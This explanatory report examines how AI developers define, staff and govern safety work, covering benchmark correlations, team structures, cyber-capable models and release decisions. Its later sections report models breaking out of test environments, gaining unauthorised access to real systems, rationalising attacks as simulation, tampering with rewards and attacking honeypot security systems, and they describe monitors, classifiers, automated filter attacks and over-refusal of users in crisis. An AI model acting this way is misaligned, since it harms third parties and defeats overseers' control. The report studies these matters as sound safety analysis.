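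Existing tests offer that manager little help. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, or standardised tests, using a definition much like Harding and Kirk-Giannini's. Of these, 79 per cent relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, so a rude joke and a recipe for nerve gas could each count as one failure. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 81 per cent tested only for known risks that the designers had specified in advance. A company that wants to rank all harms on their merits would have to produce much of the evidence itself.

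### Safetywashing

A broad definition also makes it easier to describe ordinary product improvement as safety work. Reducing factual errors makes a chatbot both safer and easier to sell, so a company could count an engineer who already does this as safety staff. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines the term as presenting gains in general capability as gains in safety, and measures how closely scores on common safety benchmarks correlate with general capability.

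The researchers first gave each model a capability score. They took 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, including mathematics problems and medical exam questions, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. Among chat models, this combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and on each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. The correlation is 100 per cent if two rankings are identical, about zero if they are unrelated, and minus 100 per cent if one is the exact reverse of the other.

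The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation is hard to tell apart from a capability test. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40 per cent as low. The table gives some of their results, with every benchmark scored so that a higher score means safer.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
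|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising superhuman AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round refusals | −31.4% |
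| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. The result could depend as much on the measure as on the subject being tested. For example, a well-calibrated model that is 70 per cent sure of its answers gets 70 per cent of them right. The Brier score, which rewards accuracy as well as calibration, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with general capability, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1 per cent.

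A developer whose new model beats its old one on TruthfulQA may have done no safety work, since a larger model would probably have scored better anyway. The improvement can still be real, because a model that repeats fewer medical myths harms fewer people, whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that a low correlation with general capabilities doesn't make a benchmark good. They studied benchmarks, not staffing, so their "around half" can't tell us what share of a company's safety staff do ordinary quality work.

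Ren and colleagues' results give little support to a definition limited to catastrophes. The bias benchmarks, which such a definition would exclude, mostly had low correlations with general capability. Benchmarks for alignment with human preferences and for supervising superhuman AI had high correlations, although these subjects are close to the centre of research on catastrophic risk. Ren and colleagues want to define AI safety research by goals that are measurably separate from general capability. Oddly, a problem could then stop being a safety problem once larger models started to solve it. They accept that the list of safety problems will change, and want researchers to concentrate on the problems that will remain or get worse.

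Later studies support the warning about benchmarks and make a single safety score look even less useful. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models differently, and that some correlated more strongly with capability than with one another. In one question from BBQ, a bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because of prejudice or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, yet this score is often the only bias result companies report with a new commercial model.

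Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that a program could score well on the R-Judge benchmark by always giving the same answer. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would catch every unsafe record and be right 52.7 per cent of the time. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines these two figures, so the program would score 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. On another benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B was the best of 18 models at not carrying out harmful tasks, but on R-Judge it labelled only 4 per cent of the safe records safe.

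### A chatbot and a user in crisis

Work on how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal user is a hard case for the narrow definition. Some users, including teenagers, have killed themselves after conversations with chatbots, and several families have sued, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. The researcher, Andrea Vallone, had led OpenAI's work on how models should respond to emotional dependence and early signs of mental distress. According to TechYes, she called this a question "with almost no established precedents".

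This is safety work under the broad definition but not under the catastrophic one, because no single conversation could cause mass casualties. But the failure may have a cause that also matters for catastrophic risk. If training has rewarded a model for agreeing with people, it may agree with a user who says that life is hopeless. A much more capable model with the same fault might tell its overseers that a dangerous experiment was safe because that was what they hoped to hear. In the models that Ren and colleagues tested, sycophancy became worse as capability rose, so developers cannot assume that the next model will be less sycophantic. Other parts of a good response, such as knowing the warning signs of suicide, probably do improve with general capability.

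The division between research fields makes the problem harder to see. In their 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list emotional over-reliance among the risks in AI ethics and sycophancy among those in AI safety, though a single conversation could involve both. They warn that when groups divide the work too cleanly, they can neglect problems that belong to both. Standard measures can also mislead. A chatbot that refused to talk to anyone who mentioned suicide would do well on a test that counted refusals, even though it left those people without support.

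Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. On their view, crisis response should be grouped with other work on harmful model behaviour. Someone who reserves "safety" for catastrophes would more naturally assign crisis response to a product team with clinical advisers.

Vallone's career fits the first arrangement better. At OpenAI she founded the Model Policy team and worked on rule-based rewards, a training method that scores a model's answers against written rules. The rules could require a model to refuse a request for a weapon or to respond gently to someone in distress. In January 2026 she joined Anthropic's alignment team under Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI in 2024 saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. Her appointment suggests that the same skills are useful for crisis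 response and alignment, though one appointment does not prove that Anthropic treats crisis response as part of alignment.

Counting crisis response as safety work need not reduce work on catastrophic risk. Suppose a company has 100 safety staff, 60 of whom work on catastrophic risk, and then reclassifies 50 people who already work on crisis response and factual errors as safety staff. The total rises to 150 and the catastrophic-risk share falls from 60 to 40 per cent, but nobody has changed jobs. However, the broader definition can weaken a promise to maintain a fixed amount of safety work. If the company had promised to keep 100 safety staff, it could now move 50 of the original 100 to product development without breaking that promise. Publishing a separate figure for catastrophic risk would reveal the change.

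### Studying, reporting and stopping a release

A company can define safety differently for different purposes. It can study a wide range of harms, because they often share causes and a researcher cannot know in advance which small failure will explain a large one. It can also report on a wide range if it gives separate results for each harm. Ren and colleagues recommend publishing each new safety benchmark's correlation with general capability, which would help readers see how much of an improvement came from a stronger model.

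The list of harms that can stop a release has to be specific, because someone must be able to say before the launch which results would be unacceptable, and a rule against "any harm" would block every model. This helps explain why company frameworks are much narrower than system cards.

However, companies can also set specific safety requirements for harms that are not catastrophic. Google already requires its models to pass a child safety test before launch. OpenAI studies crisis response with clinicians and publishes the results, but its Preparedness Framework has no threshold for crisis response. Without a threshold, the company's leaders decide how much weight to give an objection. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* describes how an OpenAI safety executive opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. OpenAI could adopt a rule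 against releasing any model that clinicians judge worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations with suicidal users. It would not have to call suicide a catastrophic risk or change its thresholds for biological weapons to do so.

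## Who handles alignment, security and misuse?

Safety work at a frontier developer involves about seven jobs, from alignment research to studying what AI does to the economy. Companies name these jobs differently and sometimes give several to one team. The jobs also depend on one another. The people who build a filter against cyberattacks, for example, need testers to tell them what the model can do and policy writers to tell them which requests are legitimate.

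| Job | What it receives | What it does | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Models at different stages of training, reports of bad behaviour | Studies why models act against their developers' intentions | Better training methods, warnings about particular models |
| Dangerous-capability tests | A new model, often with weaker safeguards | Measures how far it could help with a weapon or an attack | A rating against the company's thresholds |
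| Safeguards against misuse | The rating, a list of forbidden uses | Trains refusals, builds filters, restricts access | A protected product, records of suspicious conversations |
| Investigation of abusive accounts | Those records, tips from outsiders | Links accounts and works out what their owners are doing | Bans, new patterns for the filters to catch |
| Information security | A list of who and what needs access to which systems | Locks down, isolates and watches those systems | Safe places to train and test models, alarms |
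| Model behaviour policy | Research, expert advice, users' complaints | Writes rules for how the model should behave | A standard for training and testing |
| Societal and economic research | Usage data, surveys, interviews | Studies effects on people, work and institutions | Published findings, advice for policy staff |

Testers often work with the model in its most dangerous form. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it gives cyber evaluators versions with reduced safeguards so that they can measure the model's abilities accurately. A company therefore needs secure testing environments before it finishes the safeguards for its customers.

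Behaviour policy is the least familiar of the seven jobs. Anthropic keeps its rules for its Claude models in a document called the Constitution. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining the company to help design Claude's character and constitution. Other teams rely on the Constitution because Anthropic's automated alignment tests measure how well a model follows it. Anthropic also tried checking a sample of its training data and rewards against the Constitution, but stopped doing this routinely after finding nothing that its existing reviews had missed.

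Investigators look for patterns across conversations that a filter cannot detect in a single one. A person might use one account to ask how a hospital's booking software works and another to ask for help with a program that attacks it. Anthropic wants to have a system by January 2027 that can investigate such cases with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the company was still recruiting analysts for other dangers, to stop its AI from helping anyone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

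### Anthropic divides the work mainly by job

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with deadlines, has four main areas. Security covers theft, sabotage and manipulation of models. Safeguards covers dangerous use by customers and inside the company. Alignment is meant to ensure that models do not cause harm on their own initiative, and Policy covers what governments should do.

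The research teams are divided more finely. Anthropic's *Research* page lists Alignment, Interpretability, the Frontier Red Team, Societal Impacts and Economic Research. Interpretability researchers study how a model works internally, which could show, for instance, whether it detects that it is being tested. The Frontier Red Team studies the implications of models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. Jan Leike was leading the alignment team in January 2026.

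Later in 2026 Anthropic brought the Frontier Red Team, Societal Impacts and Economic Research together in the Anthropic Institute, led by co-founder Jack Clark. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*, the institute began with around 30 people. Sarah Heck leads a separate Public Policy team. The institute puts people who explore the limits of a model's hacking ability under the same leader as economists, and its purpose is to tell the public what Anthropic is learning. This may make it easier to publish an alarming result, but the result also has to reach the people who build filters in another part of the company.

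Anthropic has a separate group, the Alignment Stress-Testing Team, to challenge the company's conclusions. The team reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, as did the outside evaluator METR. Anthropic published both reviews, although the staff who wrote the report did not endorse every concern in them. An internal reviewer can see more than most outsiders, but works for the same employer as the people under review.

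Dividing the work by job creates many handovers. Many of the goals in Anthropic's roadmap need different departments to cooperate, and the company says it published the roadmap partly because it hopes public deadlines will make them do so. In early April 2026 the security team took charge of a company-wide effort to strengthen Anthropic's defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

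### OpenAI divides severe risks by danger

In August 2026 OpenAI told The Next Web that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. OpenAI tracks the same three dangers in its Preparedness Framework. It is unclear from this statement who leads alignment research, information security or the investigation of abusive accounts.

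OpenAI's job advertisements suggest that people working on one of these dangers both measure and reduce it. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for someone to own its preparedness strategy "end-to-end", including building capability tests, describing how an attack might happen and coordinating the safeguards. Another advertisement, *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, describes a Preparedness team within a larger group called Safety Systems and lists the team's work as measurement, mitigation and coordination.

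This arrangement needs fewer handovers than Anthropic's. A biologist who finds that a model can fill a gap in a novice's knowledge can help design the filter for that gap. However, the same leader may have to judge both how dangerous the model is and whether their own safeguards are good enough. Some dangers also fall under more than one lead. A model that hacked its company's computers to get more processing power for its own research would concern both the cyber lead and the self-improvement lead.

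OpenAI also divides its safeguards by stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, has separate parts on containing models during research, on testing and monitoring them during internal deployment, and on protecting against misuse and misalignment after release. Internal deployment means a company's use of its own model, often before the public can use it.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

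In August 2024, Google DeepMind's safety researchers described a group led by Anca Dragan, with one branch for AGI alignment and one for frontier safety. The alignment branch's work included interpretability and methods for supervising models more capable than their supervisors. The frontier safety branch developed and ran tests for dangerous capabilities. Alignment researchers and capability testers therefore shared a leader, which has not been the case at Anthropic since the Frontier Red Team joined the institute.

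At Microsoft, an Office of Responsible AI sets rules for the company, and an AI red team, founded in 2018, attacks its AI products to find weaknesses. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members into the group that built generative AI products. These arrangements may have changed since.

### A model that finds software flaws

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos models turned out to be extremely good at finding mistakes in software. Suppose a bank's software is missing a check, so one customer can read another's statements. The bank could use such a model to find and fix the mistake, but a thief could use it to steal the statements. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which the software's makers don't know about and so haven't fixed.

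#### Measuring the ability

Capability testers first find out how good the model is. This work is part of the cyber lead's area at OpenAI and the Frontier Red Team's at Anthropic.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and discovered two zero-days. Security experts also tested the model on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found new flaws and combined them into working attacks.

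The two zero-days show why testers still have work to do after they report a score to management. OpenAI had to start telling the software's maintainers about the flaws, and until the maintainers fix the flaws, the test records are worth stealing. Testers also need to state which version of the model produced the score. OpenAI's published results came from Astra with special access for cyber defenders, not from the version that most customers use.

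Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to measure. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cyber evaluations. An outside evaluator's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, although Claude had been told it had no access. In one case the fictional target also had the same name as a real website. Anthropic's security effort that spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but usually ran automated checks afterwards on only a sample of the records.

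According to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic could have assumed that the evaluator had secured the environment, while the evaluator could have assumed that Anthropic was watching the model.

Anthropic now asks evaluators to check the environment before every test. They should also let the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access, and make sure the exercise has a solution, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way round it. The instructions should say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a model is told it has no access but does, it may conclude that whatever it finds online is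 part of the simulation.

#### Choosing the customers

Companies then decide who may use the ability. In June 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos 5, the version of its new model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners and gave everyone else the restricted version, Claude Fable 5. It first offered Mythos 5 to cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, in collaboration with the US government, and planned to widen access later. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities, and then to include more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

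It is harder to tell who chooses the partners. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, describing the June release as "deliberately more conservative". She spoke for the decision but may not have made it. OpenAI's account of Astra does not name the people who choose its testers. OpenAI has also announced a council to advise on the boundary between useful cyber ability and misuse. The council's advice informs the company's tests and safeguards, but the council does not appear to have a veto.

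A mistake in approving a security firm may be hard to correct later. The people who approve the firm may check it carefully but know nothing about a contractor who joins a month later. If they don't tell the investigators how the firm said it would use the model, the investigators cannot easily distinguish the firm's normal work from an attack.

#### Writing the rules and building the filters

Someone has to define which requests are legitimate before an engineer can build a filter. A student who asks why an old software flaw was dangerous should probably get an answer, but a stranger who wants a working attack on a hospital should not. A security consultant testing that hospital may need to prove who hired them. A behaviour policy can describe these cases, but the filter still has to distinguish them from a few lines of text.

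According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 sends requests through classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. The classifiers look for requests involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. In the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cyber requests and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless ones. Anthropic had reduced the number of these mistakes since Fable 5 launched.

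OpenAI combines filters with refusal training. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. At Astra's rate, 85 out of 1,000 such requests would get past the model's own refusals. If a separate filter caught 90 per cent of those, eight or nine would still get through. The real number could be higher, because wording that gets past the model may also get past the filter. OpenAI applies stricter rules to accounts it considers higher-risk and monitors them across several conversations.

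Companies increasingly use AI to attack their own filters. Anthropic compared an automated system with people who had earned rewards for breaking its biological weapons classifiers. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the automated system won 23 of 24 contests and drew the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had taken weeks or months. This warns the filter builders sooner, although an attacker with a similar system could presumably also work faster.

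TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers for use in training. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so investigators received no records that could have alerted them.

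Anthropic later had a Claude model reread every message sent during those months. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but it now thought it more likely that similar gaps existed. In its February risk report, it had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. Apparently none of the people who ran Anthropic's filters, investigated misuse or assessed risk were responsible for listing every route to the model.

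#### Protecting the model from theft

The security team has to stop anyone from copying the model's weights. For Astra, OpenAI introduced stronger protection and encryption for the weights, isolated test environments, and tighter limits on networks and tools. Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to the systems that hold weights. Its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, which would make it harder for a thief to send the weights elsewhere.

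Anthropic has also tested much stricter measures. It built a prototype of its main systems operating under extreme security, mostly to learn how much the restrictions would reduce productivity. Another prototype checks that an answer came from a particular set of weights, so that nobody could secretly substitute a different model. To build it, Anthropic added digital signatures to its internal model traffic, and these have already exposed one rare but harmless fault. In October 2026, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of its data centres.

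The security team depends on the kind of model it is trying to contain, because the ability that makes the model worth stealing can also help to protect it. In November OpenAI was preparing a "security sprint" in which its own staff and researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, would use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in the company's systems.

The handover from security to the other teams can fail when a secure system is inconvenient. Researchers with an urgent experiment may ask for a temporary exception, which can easily outlast the experiment. Anthropic has reduced permanent access, which deals with part of this problem, and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than the company requires.

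#### Checking whether the model acts without permission

A model that can break into computers may do so even when its user has honest intentions. OpenAI tested for this with honeypots, which are tempting targets set up to see whether anyone attacks them. It gave models very hard cyber exercises and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra in none.

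That is a large improvement, but passing such a test cannot rule out rare failures. A model that misbehaved 1 per cent of the time would still have a 37 per cent chance of passing 100 independent tests (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). OpenAI therefore also monitors Astra after release. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, it may prompt the user to review the action. If a company is using Astra through its own software, the task stops. User review would be a weaker safeguard if the user approved every action without checking it.

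Anthropic has admitted that its pre-release alignment checks did not warn it of misbehaviour as serious as that in its cyber incidents. It has since added a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution, to see what the model does when it cannot win fairly. According to Casar's office, in one of the earlier incidents Mythos 5 recognised that its planned action would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.

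To prevent such behaviour, the alignment team needs help from the people who design training exercises. In reinforcement learning, a model practises these exercises and receives rewards for good results. If an exercise rewards cheating, the model may learn to cheat elsewhere. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing exercises faster than its reviewers could check them. It stopped changing them for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of those it was using. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which left faulty exercises in training for longer.

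To find out how much this matters, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real exercises that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment makes a strong case for giving reviewers more authority over training exercises, although Anthropic does not think cheating in training was the only cause of its incidents.

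#### Finding out what happens afterwards

Researchers who study society and the economy have a smaller part in the example, but they can study whether defenders are gaining more than attackers. If a model finds 10,000 flaws and the volunteers who maintain the software can repair only 500 in a month, 9,500 are still open at the end of that month. The number of discoveries would look good in a product announcement, but a hospital that uses the software would still be exposed to the unrepaired flaws. The researchers' findings could affect how quickly a company should widen access, if the people who decide on access ask for them.

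### Where the jobs overlap

In the software-flaw example, alignment, security and misuse overlap in three ways, however a company divides the work: AI agents can become insider threats, cyber ability is both useful and dangerous, and theft of a model can make the safeguards against misuse ineffective.

#### When an AI agent is the insider

If a coding agent inside an AI company copies the model's weights to an outside computer, the alignment team will want to know why, and the security team has to stop it. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat security measures such as monitoring and access control as a second defence against misalignment, in case training fails to produce a well-behaved model.

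Anthropic takes the same view in its alignment risk document from April 2026. Its safeguards include protecting the weights, isolating models during training and testing, and having AI review code changes. The document lists a model copying itself out of the company as one way a catastrophe might begin. The security team led the spring effort to strengthen Anthropic's systems, and alignment researchers studied why its models had misbehaved. The roadmap labels the plan to log all critical AI development "Cross-cutting" and does not assign it to a team.

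OpenAI has a clearer rule for emergencies. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams then have 30 minutes to confirm that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot.

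The rule to pause when in doubt matters more than the number of teams, because if all three had to agree before stopping an experiment, each could wait for the others. However, OpenAI's target for raising an alert is also 30 minutes, so an agent might continue for about an hour. In its own high-risk tests, Anthropic uses a classifier to block suspicious actions before they happen. OpenAI's monitoring also uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Research leaders with a deadline will notice that overhead, which is one reason to decide in advance who may reduce the monitoring.

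#### When the dangerous ability is also the product

A company that finds strong cyber abilities in its model has reason both to sell them and to restrict them. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to inconvenience users, including defenders, more at first than it wants in the long run. Defenders' complaints will probably reach product and sales staff, while evidence of attacks reaches the investigators, so someone has to compare the two before the company relaxes a filter.

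At OpenAI, the cyber lead under Jain is responsible for researching the danger, but the company's account of Astra does not identify who makes the final decision on this compromise. Anthropic has both a Safeguards team and product leaders who explain its releases. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has no specific threshold for hacking, so it gives less guidance on hacking than on biological weapons. A written rule could help at either company, such as one allowing wider access only after investigators have reviewed three months of use by the first group of customers.

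#### When theft removes the safeguards

Most safeguards work only while the developer runs the model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters and logs, ignore account bans, and train it to stop refusing, so a single theft could remove most of the value of a company's protections against misuse.

Anthropic's protections for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons combine work from the Security and Safeguards areas of its roadmap. They include robust classifiers, controls on trusted users and security against most attackers trying to steal the weights. OpenAI likewise strengthened both its protection of Astra's weights and its defences against misuse.

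People can gain unauthorised access to a model without stealing its weights. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an access key, which let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block biological weapons requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and the contractors did not obtain any weights. This was a security failure that could also have led to misuse because the classifiers were missing.

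## How does a model get from training to release, and who can stop it?

Before a company releases a model, its staff test it, compare the results with the company's thresholds, build safeguards and write up the evidence. Most of the people who do this work cannot stop the release. At OpenAI, the chief executive or an appointee makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated official decide together, and at Google DeepMind, a launch forum approves new models. Outside testers and most other committees only advise. Boards can intervene, but they rely largely on executives for information.

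### Forecasts and tests

The process begins before there is a finished model to test. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden data. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November. By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as if each new model could reach its High threshold for cybersecurity, and the first model it treated as High came out in February 2026. The forecast let OpenAI's engineers start on safeguards early, but a forecast alone does not oblige the company to delay anything.

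Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical capability levels, because a model may improve a lot before its next full assessment. If a model became dangerous at a score of 80 on some test, and scores could rise by 15 points between assessments, the alert threshold would have to be 65 or lower. When a model reaches the threshold, staff must analyse the risk and prepare a response, though training can continue in the meantime. The response is usually to add safeguards, but staff may raise the alert threshold instead if they conclude that the danger is still distant.

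Once OpenAI has a model that it might release, its testers must run a set of automated tests on it. They use the strongest settings and a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, since someone may later connect it to better tools. The testers can add what OpenAI calls deep dives, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.

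A company must also decide which models need the full process. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, important agents used only by its own staff, and older models whose conditions of use change greatly, for example when customers can now retrain them. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that reviews evidence on severe risks, decides whether the framework applies. This is one of the few matters on which the group's decision is final.

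Google DeepMind assesses each new frontier model before its first external release and then checks later versions for large gains in ability. It may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as giving the model to a few trusted testers, if "the appropriate governance function" accepts the risk.

### From test results to a written case

OpenAI's testers collect their results in a Capabilities Report for the advisory group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for more research. It considers the quality of the tests as well as the scores. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. That caution is sensible because leaving out a necessary safeguard could help someone build a weapon, which is worse than annoying customers with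 an unnecessary one.

A model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical needs them during development too. Staff list the ways the harm could happen, choose safeguards against each, and decide how well those safeguards have to work. For a model that could help someone make a toxin, they might argue that it reliably refuses such requests, that monitors would catch anyone who got past the refusals, or that only vetted laboratories can use the relevant abilities. For a model that might misbehave on its own, they might argue that it lacks the access needed to do damage.

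They set out this reasoning in a Safeguards Report, along with an estimate of the remaining risk. The advisory group then recommends release, further tests or stronger protection. OpenAI wants the group to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which can cover several models. In it, the company's experts have to assess the risks and explain why the benefits justify them. Other employees look for weak reasoning and missing evidence, and the decision-makers receive their comments along with the report. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. GovAI notes that Anthropic can use the reports to say that the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high, even when the company decides to go ahead.

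Google DeepMind requires a safety case for a model that reaches a critical capability level. A corporate governance body must approve the case before general release, according to a summary by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas.

Outside experts test some models and read some of this evidence, but they have little formal power. OpenAI uses them when it thinks a model warrants it and suitable testers are available. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had early access to Gemini 3, and Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode assessed it independently.

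Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers are more detailed. A reviewer cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone there, and may publish disagreements with the company. A full review is compulsory if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Otherwise, it is compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, asks for one.

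The timing also limits what a reviewer can do. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board, and asks for their comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive has approved it. Anthropic wants to complete reviews earlier and may make this a rule.

### Who makes the decision

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or a delegate decides whether to release a model and accept the remaining risk. They can do so without the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", meaning that it cannot delay a launch by withholding its advice. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair, who has the last word within the group. Altman can therefore choose the chair and then reject the chair's advice. The group may still have influence if someone is willing to put a warning in writing, because having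 ignored it would reflect very badly on him after an accident.

Sandhini Agarwal had led the group for two months by April 2025, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, which also reports that OpenAI described a rotating leadership with one-year terms. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reports that she left the company in July 2026. She may have given up the chair before then, since a one-year term would have ended in early 2026. OpenAI's framework does not name the group's members, and its August 2026 announcements about Astra do not identify the chair.

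The Safety and Security Committee is above the chief executive and oversees safety for the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee can review decisions and demand reports from management, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Altman was an original member of the committee in May 2024, but by September he had left and OpenAI had named Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. A committee without the chief executive is better placed to overrule him, but it needs to learn of a problem in time. If it met every three months while OpenAI released a model every month, most releases would happen between meetings.

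At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the company's safety framework. Both have to approve the Risk Report and the plans that depend on it, so on paper the officer can block a release by refusing. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the two. The officer also reviews major contracts and checks that the safety work has enough resources.

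Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report after this decision. However, both must approve the decision if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the danger already posed by other companies' models. The board must also approve any change to the policy, in consultation with the trust.

Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, but Google does not say in its description who sits on it. A separate AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet, makes recommendations about long-term risks and opportunities. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework gave its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council as examples of bodies that could approve a response to an alert. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review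 of the April 2026 update, calls the new governance section "thin" and criticises its reliance on internal judgment.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
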